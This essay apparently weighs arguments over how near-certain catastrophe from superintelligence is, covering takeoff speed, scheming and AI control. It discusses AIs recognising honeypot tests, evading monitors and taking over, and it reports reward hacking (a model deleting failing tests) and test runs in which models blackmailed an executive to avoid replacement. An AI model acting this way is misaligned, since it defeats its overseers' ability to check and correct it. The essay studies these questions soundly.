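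There is also little sign so far of a single group pulling far ahead. In November, Zvi noted in *AI #195* that OpenAI's newest model had matched Anthropic's on Epoch's index. If progress accelerates, though, a lead of a few weeks could matter much more than it does now.

All this counts most against a jump from the technology companies already use. It counts less against Byrnes, who expects the jump to come from a different method, though language models keep improving, which weakens his first step and leaves less time for a rival method to overtake them. If AI automates its own research as early as 2027, Greenblatt's estimate of a 10 per cent chance of a large jump before that point now looks somewhat high. What happens afterwards is much less certain. There would be far more computing power by then and a great many AI researchers looking for better methods, and Greenblatt thinks both make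 a sudden breakthrough more likely.

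## How far near-certainty depends on a discontinuity

Someone who thinks a discontinuous takeoff is unlikely can still be almost certain of catastrophe, but only if she expects a gradual takeoff to end nearly as badly. Another weighted average shows how badly. Write d for the probability that takeoff is discontinuous, given that somebody builds superintelligence. Then

total risk = d × (risk given a discontinuity) + (1 − d) × (risk given gradual progress).

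Suppose that the probability of a discontinuity, d, is 20 per cent and that a discontinuity makes catastrophe certain. Discontinuous takeoffs then contribute 20 percentage points to the total risk. For the total to reach 95 per cent, gradual takeoffs must contribute the other 75 points. Since a gradual takeoff has a probability of 80 per cent, the risk of catastrophe given one must be about 94 per cent. If the forecaster instead puts that risk at 35 per cent, d must be about 92 per cent to reach the same total.

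| Risk given gradual progress | Total risk if d is 20% | d needed for a total of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 94% |
| 35% | 48% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% | 90% |
| 70% | 76% | 83% |
| 90% | 92% | 50% |
| 94% | 95% | 20% |

These inputs are illustrative, though 20 per cent is also Greenblatt's estimate of the chance of a jump worth two years of progress at some point before extremely capable superintelligence. The table assumes that nobody survives a discontinuity, which makes near-certainty easier to reach. If the risk given a discontinuity is instead 97 per cent, a forecaster with a gradual risk of 35 per cent must put d, the probability of a discontinuity, at about 97 per cent to be near-certain.

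A discontinuity can by itself support near-certainty of catastrophe only for someone who is nearly certain the discontinuity will happen. Yudkowsky does not claim to be, but he thinks gradual progress would be about as deadly, so his forecast depends on whether he is right about gradual progress.

### What a sudden jump takes away

A jump is dangerous mainly because it removes chances to notice and correct mistakes. In a gradual takeoff, AI systems roughly as good as skilled people at programming, AI research and computer security exist for some time before far stronger ones do. Shlegeris described what difference this makes in the comments under *The Problem*, MIRI's August 2025 summary of the case for catastrophe.

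Near-human systems would serve as a warning by making it obvious how powerful AI had become. Researchers could study them to find out when serious misalignment appears and which remedies work. The systems could also do research, including on how to make their successors safe. Developers could use them for some jobs instead of an untrusted superintelligence. Near-human systems might be misaligned too, but Shlegeris thinks people could probably control them. If AI jumped suddenly to superintelligence, a world much like today's would have to face it without any of these benefits.

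*What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes at length from the philosopher Will MacAskill's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which makes a similar point. MacAskill thinks it is a mistake to ask whether humans can align a strong superintelligence, because people would first have to align or control something slightly weaker than AGI. They would then use that system to help align or control AGI, and use both to help with something slightly stronger.

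This plan has many steps, but the risks of failure compound only across steps where a failure would be final. If there were ten such steps, each with a 95 per cent chance of success, the whole plan would succeed only 60 per cent of the time. If an early step fails while the system is too weak to take over, people can try again.

Gradual progress would also reduce a superhuman AI's advantage over its opponents. An army from 1940 would have crushed any army from 1840, but in 1940 it had to fight other armies with tanks and aircraft. Similarly, an AI system that could overwhelm the world of 2026 might be no match for the world that eventually builds it, where companies, police forces and armies would already use systems almost as capable. People who argue that a superintelligence would easily win usually compare it with humans who have no such help.

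That comparison is reassuring only if the other AI systems side with people. If every developer used similar training methods and the resulting systems had similar hidden aims, those systems might act together. A takeoff that is gradual up to human level could also become abrupt after that.

A fast but continuous takeoff might leave too little time to use any of these advantages. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander estimates the time between AGI and an AI system that could produce a century's worth of new technology in a year, giving a 25 per cent chance that it is less than two years and a 50 per cent chance that it is less than ten. Even if every gap of less than two years ended in catastrophe, a forecaster who accepted these odds would have to put the risk at 93 per cent for longer gaps to reach 95 per cent overall.

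### The argument under MIRI's post

*The Problem* stated that once AI can do something at all, it very soon does it far better than any human. One of its examples was Go, where AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. In the discussion under the post, Greenblatt objected that the claim was false of chess, mathematics, essay writing and computer programming, and that it was true of Go only if one measured progress from professional level.

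A defender of the post admitted that the wording was exaggerated, but asked whether three years with near-human AI would really change the conclusion. Shlegeris replied that such a period makes it much more complicated to work out whether AI will take over and that, having done the analysis, he thinks takeover is about three times less likely.

If the window cuts the risk of takeover threefold, anyone who expects the window cannot be near-certain of takeover, because the risk would be 33 per cent even if takeover were certain without it. Shlegeris gave no calculation for the factor of three, so it is best read as his judgement. He still puts the overall risk at about 35 per cent, so he does not think the window makes people safe.

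Another defender of the post thought the optimists were the overconfident ones, because they claimed to know what the window would look like. He listed several of their hopes, such as a breakthrough in understanding how AI systems work, a pause at the last moment, or slightly superhuman systems that solve alignment. He granted that each might come true, but expected them to fail together. A participant on the other side answered by giving a probability of about 35 per cent to a single favourable course of events, in which AI systems do not begin scheming until after they outperform top experts, and people have time to hand the safety work over to them. Something else could still go wrong in that case, but if only a fifth of that 35 per cent ended in survival, that would be 7 per cent, more than the 5 per cent that a 95 per cent forecast of catastrophe leaves for all routes to survival.

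Shlegeris quoted the post's claim that people must solve many problems on the first critical try, when an AI system first becomes able to take over. He thought this claim depended on a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky joined the discussion to disagree, comparing the situation to a city raising a dragon that will one day be strong enough to burn it down. However much the keepers learn from the baby dragon, the city will be destroyed if those lessons fail on the adult. Yudkowsky argued that this is true whether the dragon grows up in a day or a decade, and that a hundred dragons with different owners, growing at slightly different rates, would present the same problem.

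The analogy shows that some risk remains no matter how slowly the dragon grows. Shlegeris accepted this but said Yudkowsky was making a much stronger claim, that the keepers' methods will probably fail. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, even if nobody has tested it there. Whether a method still works under new conditions depends on what has changed, which the analogy doesn't specify.

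### Needing to succeed the first time and learning beforehand

In an earlier disagreement with Yudkowsky, Christiano separated the claim that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try from the claim that they can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before it. He accepts the first claim but rejects the second, and thinks Yudkowsky often conflates them. Carlsmith also counts the first critical try among the central difficulties, so several people whose estimates are much lower accept this part of the pessimists' case.

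In May 2026 Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). He does not claim there that earlier learning is useless. He claims that it may be insufficient, and that neither learning nor continuity turns a project with one chance into a project with several. He uses three historical cases:

- NASA built its Viking 1 Mars lander to accept software updates from Earth, so that engineers could fix problems they had not foreseen. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect the ageing battery. It accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander never received another update. The error had destroyed the means of correcting errors.
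- NASA lost contact with another spacecraft, Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit round Mars. The likeliest cause is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked slowly during eleven months of flight and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers knew the physics and had experience from earlier probes, but tests on Earth had not reproduced those eleven months.
- France used the lessons of the First World War to build the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its borders. It left a gap at the Ardennes forest because its commanders thought an army would need at least three days to get through, and probably a week. The Germans crossed faster than that. The invasion was a continuous process in which one unit followed another, but France had no time to learn from the first units and rebuild its defences.

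Viking 1 is the closest parallel to AI, because a superintelligence that resisted correction would also disable the means people were counting on to fix their mistakes. Together, the cases are good evidence that having only one chance is a serious handicap, even for careful people who have prepared for years.

These cases are much weaker evidence about how often such people fail. Yudkowsky chose them because they ended badly, and Viking 1 had worked on the surface of Mars for six years before the update. In the 2025 discussion, a commenter who broadly agreed with him noted that although many satellites fail, many work the first time. Under gradual progress, a forecaster with a d of 20 per cent needs a failure rate of about 15 in 16 to justify near-certainty.

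Yudkowsky gives a figure of about that size for a different kind of team, imagined engineers who boast that their probe will still be within reach after launch because it can receive software updates. He says it would be crazy to put their chance of success as high as 10 per cent. He thinks AI companies are less serious than NASA was. If that is why their only attempt would fail, the high estimate depends on a judgement about the companies' competence as well as on their having only one chance.

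A commenter under *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* defended Yudkowsky with an analogy. Alice asks whether she and Bob will sell enough paintings this month to pay their rent, and Bob complains that she is overlooking how income helps people pay rent. His complaint does not answer her question, which is whether they will have enough income. Similarly, saying that people can learn from weaker systems does not answer Yudkowsky, who is asking whether they will learn enough. This is fair, but both sides still need to estimate how much people will learn, just as someone who is 95 per cent sure that the rent will not be paid needs to have estimated the sales.

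### When AI systems start plotting and when they could win

Shlegeris tried to replace the analogy with something more specific. He distinguishes the level of capability at which AI systems built with current methods would probably begin to plot against people from the level at which they would be strong enough to succeed. He sees no good reason to expect these levels to be close together. Individual humans, for instance, are clever enough to plot against others but generally can't overpower humanity.

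If plotting starts well after AI systems have become better than people at everything, developers will for a while have very capable helpers that are not working against them. If it starts much earlier, developers can catch weak systems plotting, try remedies and see whether the plotting stops. The worst case is that AI systems start plotting to take over at almost the same time as they become able to. A sudden jump in capability makes this much more likely because it carries AI past both points at once. Shlegeris called his arguments plausible but not very robust.

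The commenter who had mentioned satellites objected that early plotting does not remove the problem, because if developers cure plotting in weak systems, the cure must still work in strong ones. He said AI differs from other technology that people test before use because an AI system might detect whether it has a genuine opportunity to take over. He compared it to a satellite that can run only one set of software in testing and only another after launch. Engineers could remove every fault they found in testing and still not know what the satellite would do in orbit.

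Developers can try to get round this with a honeypot, a test that looks to the AI like a real chance to seize power. The test reveals less if the AI can recognise it. Suppose, for illustration, that a new system is equally likely to be safe or hostile, that a safe system always passes, and that a hostile system passes only when it realises it is being tested.

| Chance that a hostile system recognises the test | Chance that a system which passes is safe |
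|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 100% | 50% |

Developers learn almost nothing from a test that the AI almost always recognises, even though every system that takes it may pass. The commenter doubted that anyone could build a honeypot convincing enough to fool a superintelligence. Shlegeris answered that developers can use honeypots on weaker systems and improve their training methods on those systems.

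They agreed more than the tone of the discussion suggested. Shlegeris thought it would be foolish to assume that AI systems will behave well with power just because they behaved well without it. He hopes to establish, before AI systems become strong enough to win, that they are not adversaries, which would make the move to greater power much less frightening. Whether people can establish this depends on what aims AI systems have and how well they can hide those aims. The shape of takeoff only affects how long people have to find out.

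### Two dozen changes, and safeguards that fail together

Yudkowsky then explained why he expects failure even if progress is gradual. He supposed that two dozen things change between the period when people can observe failures and the period when a failure kills them. Researchers notice early forms of twelve in weaker systems, imagine six more in advance and recreate them on purpose, and are surprised by the last six. If those six surprises break a third of the tested solutions, the result is fatal even though the other two thirds still work.

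One commenter disputed the last step, asking why everyone would die if two thirds of the solutions still work. If several monitors check for signs of hostile planning, and people will shut the system down when any of them raises the alarm, the AI has to get past every monitor to avoid being shut down.

The chance of safety depends heavily on whether every safeguard must hold or one is enough. Suppose there are three safeguards, and each holds with probability two thirds, independently of the others. If all three must hold, the chance of safety is (2/3)³, or about 30 per cent. If one is enough, catastrophe happens only if all three fail, so the chance of safety is 1 − (1/3)³, or about 96 per cent.

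Safeguards are seldom independent, though, especially against an opponent looking for a way past all of them. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a shared flaw that defeats all three, for instance because the AI has learned to think in a way that no monitor understands. If there is no shared flaw, each safeguard holds independently with a probability of 83 per cent, so its overall reliability is still two thirds.

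| What safety requires | Independent safeguards | Safeguards with a possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| All three hold | 30% | 46% |
| At least one holds | 96% | 80% |

If the safeguards always held or failed together, both figures would be 67 per cent. Even if safety requires every safeguard to hold, as Yudkowsky's example assumes, that alone does not make catastrophe nearly certain. With independent safeguards of this quality, the chance of safety falls below 5 per cent only if at least eight are needed.

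*Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, an imaginary dialogue between a pessimist and a questioner, points out that this looks like the multiple-stage fallacy, which Yudkowsky accuses optimists of committing. If people must handle 24 independent changes and have a 95 per cent chance of handling each, they have only a 29 per cent chance of handling them all. To have a 90 per cent chance overall, they would need about 99.6 per cent on each. But the changes may not be independent. Programs learned to draw hands, birds, colours and composition together, though by the same logic someone could have argued that no program would ever draw pictures people enjoy, because it would have to master each separately. The questioner asks why AI systems could not learn good behaviour in the same way, and the pessimist replies only that the question is stupid.

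In the comments on MIRI's post, Shlegeris and others asked what the two dozen changes were. Yudkowsky's examples included AI becoming smarter than any individual human, then smarter than humanity, and each generation of AI systems writing the next. Shlegeris replied that machine learning does not usually produce many large changes at once. If progress is gradual, most of these changes should arrive one at a time, and people can learn from each before the next. If they all arrive together, the example again depends on something very close to a discontinuity.

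This reply does not cover the first time an AI system could win. However slowly everything else changes, nobody can observe how a system behaves with a real opportunity to win until it has one. Gradual progress might therefore reduce the number of untested changes from two dozen to a few, which should lower the estimate considerably, but not to near zero.

Part of the remaining disagreement is about evidence. Yudkowsky pointed out that Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, was deleting tests that its programs failed instead of fixing the programs. This is reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a good score by a trick. He asked how many such failures his opponents needed to see before they expected another. Shlegeris answered that many people, including Yudkowsky, had predicted reward hacking years before it became a problem. He named emergent misalignment and subliminal learning as better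 examples of surprises. In emergent misalignment, training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave in many others. In subliminal learning, one model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to the trait.

Shlegeris said he would start to expect trouble at every stage if surprises of this kind appeared with each tenfold increase in effective computing power and researchers could not find them in weaker models even when they knew what to look for. He did not think this had happened often. Yudkowsky said that what researchers could have found in weaker models was irrelevant, because people die if researchers miss one crucial fact, even if they could have found it. Shlegeris replied that he was asking what gradual progress would make possible, because Yudkowsky had claimed that the problem would be huge however gradual progress was.

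A commenter under the dialogue suggested more generally that a team that keeps discovering problems only after they occur, and then fixes them, is unlikely to prevent the one problem it must not let happen, while a team that usually prevents problems deserves somewhat more confidence. On this view, a long series of successful repairs counts slightly against the developers.

### Whether the book assumes a discontinuity

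The same dispute resumed in September 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Clara Collier, reviewing the book in *Asterisk* under the title *More Was Possible*, argued that they could not justify their certainty without "some radical discontinuity". Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity gets only one shot at the real test. Collier thought this followed only if present systems are so different from superintelligence that studying them teaches people nothing about it. If progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, she expected people to have more than one shot.

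Collier also complained that the book barely defends a sudden takeoff, giving it only two sentences in the introduction. Yudkowsky had once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but she thought it had already spent plenty of time there. She reported that Yudkowsky had responded to an early version of her review by saying that his arguments do not depend on a fast takeoff, but she disagreed.

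Harms, the MIRI researcher, defended *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He thinks an explosion of self-improvement is at least somewhat likely, but that the book's core argument does not require one. The book's fictional takeover deliberately features an AI that cannot improve itself much and becomes vastly superintelligent only after it has disempowered humanity. Harms also compares the problem to discovering an asteroid too late for more than one attempt to deflect it. All previous experience with spacecraft would be useful, but people would still have only one attempt. Similarly, researchers may learn something from a weaker AI that tries to take over and fails, but this does not give them experience with an AI that can succeed.

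Harms has the better argument about the number of chances, since Collier was wrong to infer from continuous progress that there would be several attempts at the final goal. But Harms's asteroid analogy doesn't establish that a single attempt will fail. With good spacecraft and a well-understood asteroid, one attempt might have an excellent chance of success. Harms says it is hard to predict whether the first dangerous superintelligence will be much like current models. That uncertainty is a good reason to worry, but it doesn't support near-certainty, because earlier work is more likely to carry over if the systems are similar.

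In the comments on his post, Clara Collier conceded that her original wording was wrong to make everything depend on an explosion of self-improvement, but she still thought the argument needed a radical break between the first AGI and the systems before it. Her main complaint was that the book claims current methods will necessarily fail, which is much harder to establish than that they might fail, and doesn't establish it. She would have agreed with a book that called the chance of everyone dying unacceptably high.

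Collier also challenged Harms's assumption that every misaligned superintelligence could take over the world. Whether one could depends on how well the world can resist as well as on how clever the system is. Designing a biological weapon, for example, might require many slow experiments that no amount of thinking can replace. She therefore expects a wide range of ability levels at which AI systems surpass human experts but cannot yet defeat everyone, and she thinks what people do during that period matters a great deal.

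In the book's story, the developers of an AI called Sable apply a new technique and leave it to think for sixteen hours overnight, during which it makes a workable plan to escape. Collier saw this as an obvious discontinuity. Another commenter corrected several of her details. In the book, Sable's thoughts were not unprecedented, but it had only now become clever enough to carry them out. The developers also combined three technical advances, which he compared to the several advances that separate one real generation of models from the next. Even so, he expected reality to be more continuous than the story.

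A third commenter thought that her point survived the corrections, since Sable's new way of thinking both makes it more capable and breaks the monitoring. But he added that a more gradual story would be easy to tell. An ordinary update might scramble the AI's reasoning enough to make the monitoring fail without making the AI more capable, or Sable might behave well while the developers relaxed its restrictions. Shlegeris makes a similar concession in his review, *I enjoyed most of IABIED*. He thinks a real company would scale up the new technique step by step, but that if the company were as careless as he expects, the outcome would probably still be bad. The discontinuity in the story is therefore weak evidence that the argument needs one.

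Several other readers shared Collier's impression. Scott Alexander thought the authors imagine an AI that becomes frightening too fast for anyone to notice, and he did not understand why they imagine this. The computer scientist Boaz Barak found an unstated assumption that a sharp threshold separates superintelligence from everything before it. *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence* argues that the authors have tried to adopt a broader view, closer to that of mainstream researchers, but still sound as if they are reasoning from their older picture of a sudden takeoff.

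MacAskill thinks large, sharp leaps in intelligence now look unlikely. He allows that AI might go from automating AI research to true superintelligence within months or years, but that is far slower than the "days or seconds" Yudkowsky once considered. He objects that the book moves straight from current models to strong superintelligence and skips the period when people could put huge amounts of AI labour to work on alignment. Yudkowsky replies that there will be only one critical try anyway, but this seems misguided to MacAskill for the reason Christiano gave.

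Shlegeris's review gives the clearest account of where the case for near-certainty depends on a discontinuity. He is quite sympathetic to the claim that everyone would die if somebody built superintelligence with current techniques in a world like today's. He sees two ways to extend this to the claim that everyone will die if anybody ever builds it. The first is to argue that superintelligence will arrive in a world like today's, either because it comes very soon or because weaker AI has little effect before then. He used this argument himself until he changed his mind about takeoff. The second is to accept that the world may be very different by then, with powerful AI already in use and far more experienced researchers, and to argue that none of this will make a difference. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares now rely on the second argument, which requires no discontinuity, but offer almost no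 support for it in their book.

The pessimists can fairly answer that they don't need certainty to justify their policy. *The title is reasonable* describes some critics as disagreeing with the book's main thesis only by degree. *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that it is hard to be more than 90 per cent confident that everything that has to go right will, which leaves at least a 10 per cent chance that a race to superintelligence ends in ruin. That figure is the top of MacAskill's own range for existential risk from AI, which was 1 to 10 per cent, depending on the definition. A 10 per cent chance of ruin may well be enough reason to stop, but it doesn't support an estimate of 95 per cent.

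## Whether AI systems acquire dangerous aims by default

A forecaster who expects AI to improve gradually can still be nearly certain of catastrophe if she thinks present methods almost always produce systems with dangerous aims. MIRI makes a claim of roughly this strength in *The Problem*, which calls human extinction the "expected outcome" if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods. MIRI's research leaders would put the chance at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive response from governments. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) finds the same thesis in Yudkowsky and Soares's book and rejects it. The paper restates the thesis as the claim that future AI systems will have preferences very different from human ones and will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

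The claim has three steps:

1. Training does not reliably give a system the aims its developers intended.
2. Most of the aims it could end up with instead give it a reason to seek power over people.
3. Once such a system is able to win, the result is a catastrophe and not a compromise that people could live with.

None of the steps depends on the speed or shape of takeoff. If the second and third are each 99 per cent likely, given the steps before them, the first must be about 97 per cent likely for the combined probability to reach 95 per cent.

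### What evolution shows about training

Developers train an AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, not by specifying its aims directly, and they cannot tell from the numbers what the system is trying to achieve. MIRI's best-known reason for expecting this to go wrong is an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, yet people do not care mainly about doing so. They evolved, among other things, a taste for sweet and fatty food, which was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. MIRI reasons that if such a simple target did not end up in human minds, developers should not expect their own targets to end up in AI systems.

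Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, objected in 2023 that the analogy between evolution and AI training compares the wrong things. Evolution shapes an adult's wants only indirectly. It selects genes that build a brain with certain learning rules and built-in rewards, and the person then acquires wants over a lifetime of learning, during which evolution can't correct them. Developers, by contrast, repeatedly adjust the network itself in response to what it does.

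Pope argues that people want ice cream because they have eaten it and their brains rewarded them for it. Nobody in the Stone Age wanted it, so the desire is not an old aim going astray in a new environment. The lesson for developers is to avoid rewarding behaviour they don't want, which is less alarming than MIRI's lesson but harder to follow than it sounds. When Claude Sonnet deleted the tests that its programs failed, training had probably rewarded similar tricks, though nobody at Anthropic wanted them.

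Pope's objection greatly weakens the analogy, but it does not show that training goes well. Even if we accept the analogy, evolution is a single case. After one failure in one attempt, Laplace's rule gives a 67 per cent chance that the next attempt fails.

Christiano suggested in 2022 that animal breeding is a better comparison for AI training than natural selection, because breeders choose the traits they want. He thought that humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely have those traits across the whole present range of human behaviour. With careful breeders, the process might break down only far beyond present human abilities. MIRI's post grants that training is much less random than natural selection, but argues that both find simple solutions that barely work and then build on them. That is a reason to expect flawed aims, but it doesn't show how flawed they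 will be, and a breeder who keeps checking the animals can remove many flaws.

An experiment by Langosco, whose defence of high estimates came up earlier, and his colleagues illustrates the problem on a small scale. They trained a system to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the system often ran past it to the end. It had learned to go right, which in training had earned the same reward as going for the coin. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels largely prevented this.

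The experiment partly supports both sides. When two aims led to the same behaviour, training did not determine which one the system learned, as MIRI would expect, but the developers could determine it with a few well-chosen examples. For a superintelligence, the two aims might be "behave well" and "behave well until you can take over". Developers cannot safely supply the examples that distinguish these aims, and convincing imitations are hard to make.

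Another difficulty is that somebody has to decide which aims are right. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* points out that Anthropic trains Claude partly to follow a written constitution, and asks whether Claude has the correct position on population ethics, a subject on which philosophers disagree. Having the correct position matters more for handing the future to an AI than for avoiding a takeover, because a system could be badly wrong about population ethics and still let people switch it off.

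### Counting possible aims

An unintended aim is dangerous if it gives a system reasons to resist people. MIRI's example is an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. People in its way are obstacles, like a wall. Shutting the system down or changing its goal would also stop the ball reaching the top, so a capable enough system would try to prevent both. More power and resources would help with this goal and with almost any other.

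The counting argument adds that, among all possible goals, goals of this kind greatly outnumber those compatible with human survival, so a superintelligence will probably have an unsafe goal. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general form: if there are many more Xs than Ys, and no strong reason to expect a Y, then an X is much more likely.

Carlsmith gave a more careful version of this argument in his 2023 report on scheming, which means pretending to be aligned in order to gain power later. A system that earns high scores honestly needs fairly specific goals, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well during training helps it survive and pursue that goal afterwards. In this sense, there are more schemers than honest systems among those that score well.

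Nora Belrose and Pope argue against this reasoning in AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* by showing that it leads to a false conclusion. For example, a network can be trained to add pairs of four-digit numbers on 992 examples. There are 100 million such pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair has about 430 million digits. Requiring the right answers on the 992 examples shortens that number by only about 4,300 digits. Almost none of the remaining assignments get even half of the other pairs right. By this reasoning, the network should fail on new problems, but such networks do learn to add.

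The bad solutions are also easy to reach. Researchers who rewarded networks for failing on new data got networks that were almost perfect on the training examples but no better than chance on new ones. Many of these lay close to the network that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5 per cent on new data. Training evidently favours some solutions heavily over others, so we can infer little about which one it will find from the number of solutions of each kind. Relying on that number makes the same mistake as treating all arrangements of atoms as equally likely.

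Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI will have a goal that someone could replace without changing its abilities. They think it will learn many habits suited to different situations, and that "goal" is a label people put on the resulting behaviour. Bensinger, however, says a system has a goal in the dangerous sense if it steers events towards some outcome, however messy its machinery and even if no separate component contains the goal. Anyone who wants an AI to run a company for a year wants it to do some of this steering.

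A commenter objected to the comparison with addition, arguing that networks generalise well now partly because researchers found that they generalised poorly and spent years fixing it. Nobody has yet done the same for scheming. The comparison is encouraging if people can fail several times before they find a solution, but they can't do that on the first critical try. The networks in these examples also faced new problems much like those they were trained on, whereas a real opportunity to take over would be unlike anything in training.

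Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he puts more weight on a looser version of his argument. In that version, there seem to be many ways for a system to become a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a reason to think that training avoids them. That is sensible, but a substantial probability can be far below 97 per cent. In the report, Carlsmith put the probability at about 25 per cent for goal-directed systems trained with ordinary methods and sophisticated enough to scheme.

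### Whether an AI that won would spare people

Christiano and Soares disagreed about part of the third step in 2023. The Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI with the resources of the solar system, let alone of other stars, would give up very little by leaving people alive. Christiano argued that it would therefore need only a trivial amount of concern for them to do so, perhaps a trillionth of what it cares about. By concern he meant a slight respect for what existing, weaker beings want. People have a little of this concern for weaker creatures, and a system that learned from human behaviour might too.

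Soares replied that this is a very particular thing to care about. An AI with many strange preferences might well have some that involve people, but people would not welcome most of the ways it could care about them. It might prefer altered humans, or something that only resembles humans. It would pursue that preference as inventively as any other, so a small amount of the wrong kind of concern would not save anyone.

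Christiano thought an AI takeover might kill billions of people, either through fighting or through the AI's industry if the AI did not protect them. He put the chance of a takeover at 22 per cent and the chance that most humans would die as a result at 11 per cent, so he gave a takeover a 50 per cent chance of killing most people. Someone who accepts that ratio cannot put the chance of extinction above about 50 per cent, even if she is certain of a takeover.

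The disagreement makes much less difference to the chance of a permanent loss of control. If people survive only because a superintelligence can spare them a little sunlight, they no longer decide what happens in the future. Shlegeris regards this as a very bad outcome even if everyone now alive survives. So the third step is well supported as a claim about loss of control, but much less so as a claim that "everyone dies". The main uncertainty is in the first two steps.

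### Byrnes's second post and the kind of AI that arrives

Byrnes thinks the optimists are reasoning about the wrong kind of AI, though he guesses in *Foom & Doom 1* that fewer than 5 per cent of people in AI safety share his view. *Foom & Doom 2* explains why he expects brain-like AI to be ruthless even though today's language models mostly behave decently.

Language models first learn to predict human writing. The prediction then becomes the output, so a model that predicts a polite answer gives one. It picks up human habits, including decent ones, without needing a motive for each. Human brains don't automatically turn predictions into behaviour, so someone can predict exactly what a rude colleague will say without saying it too. People copy others when they want to, and Byrnes thinks those wants come from reinforcement, through which the brain learns to repeat whatever its built-in rewards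 favour.

Those rewards include social ones. Most people enjoy being liked and feel bad when a friend suffers, and Byrnes credits such drives with much of human kindness. A brain-like AI would have whatever rewards its engineers wrote, and nobody knows how to write these drives as a program. Rewarding good behaviour is a poor substitute, because if the reward depends only on what the engineers can see, the AI learns either to satisfy them or to avoid being caught, and they may be unable to tell which during training. Unless someone makes a conceptual breakthrough, Byrnes expects an AI that pursues its goals with no concern for whether people live or die, without even the trillionth part of kindness that Christiano hopes for.

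Byrnes accepts that Claude's good behaviour is some evidence about present language models, so most of his disagreement with those models' defenders is about which kind of AI will arrive. Suppose brain-like AI would make catastrophe certain, while superintelligence built from language models would carry a 35 per cent risk. Greenblatt gave language models a 65 per cent chance of being the main route to automated AI research if AGI comes before 2035. If every other route were as dangerous as Byrnes fears brain-like AI would be, the total risk would be 58 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, a forecaster would have to be about 92 per cent sure that brain-like AI will arrive first.

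The two kinds may not stay separate. Companies train language models with increasing amounts of reinforcement learning, and Byrnes notes that a pessimist about language models could use many of his arguments to predict that later ones will be more dangerous. But *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* observes that models have stayed "really nice and somewhat naive" as this training has increased, and concludes that developers are largely succeeding in making them do what people intend. Byrnes's forecast also allows for the breakthrough he says is missing. In 2025 he guessed that AGI was probably 5 to 25 years away, and he is himself working on how to give such an AI humane motives.

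### Greenblatt's contrary estimate

In a comment on MIRI's post, Greenblatt gave about a 35 per cent chance that scheming does not start early and people hand the safety work over to AI systems in time. He put the chance of the first part at around 60 per cent, meaning that in the vast majority of situations systems do not scheme until somewhat after they surpass top human experts at nearly everything. He thought scheming might not come naturally to systems built with the relevant methods, after a moderate amount of ordinary trial and error.

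Together, the two figures imply that the handover has about a 58 per cent chance of succeeding if the first part comes true. Greenblatt also saw other ways to reach a good outcome, though they take more effort.

He made a rough calculation to show why the handover might work. Suppose the systems do the equivalent of 3 million years of human work every year, and the company devotes a fifth of that to alignment. In two months they would do about as much alignment work as 10,000 top experts could do in eight years. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes a similar plan, in which people first build a replacement for human researchers that they can trust with wide powers, then direct it to solve the remaining problems of aligning much stronger AI.

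The MIRI defender in the discussion thought this came close to assuming the answer, because it starts with AI systems that are already aligned well enough to do open-ended research. He saw no reason to expect methods that work on current models to work on such systems. Greenblatt answered that if the systems are not scheming, people can test them directly and try more than once. But the work he wants to hand over is unusually hard to check. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* says the systems would have to be wise even in fields where feedback is poor or absent, and competent at "messy, and conceptually confusing work". A system with no hostile aim might still produce alignment research that only looks good.

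That is a serious objection to 35 per cent, but a near-certain forecast requires much more. To reach a 95 per cent chance of catastrophe, someone who accepts Greenblatt's 60 per cent must give humanity at most an 8 per cent chance of survival if systems do not scheme until after they surpass the experts, and no chance otherwise. If she rejects the 60 per cent, she needs evidence that scheming starts earlier.

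### What AI systems did in 2025 and 2026

In *Agentic Misalignment*, a widely discussed test from 2025, Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of the email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive intended to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried blackmail in 96 per cent of runs. In a variant where the model first considered whether it was being tested, it used blackmail in 55 per cent of runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5 per cent of runs where it said the situation was a test.

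The scenario shows that a model can choose a harmful act to protect itself or its task, and that its behaviour in situations that look like tests may poorly predict its behaviour elsewhere. But Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the model few other options. One researcher reported that the model chose the harmful act far less often after he removed an instruction to put the goal first. He doubted that "scheming" was the right word for the cases that remained.

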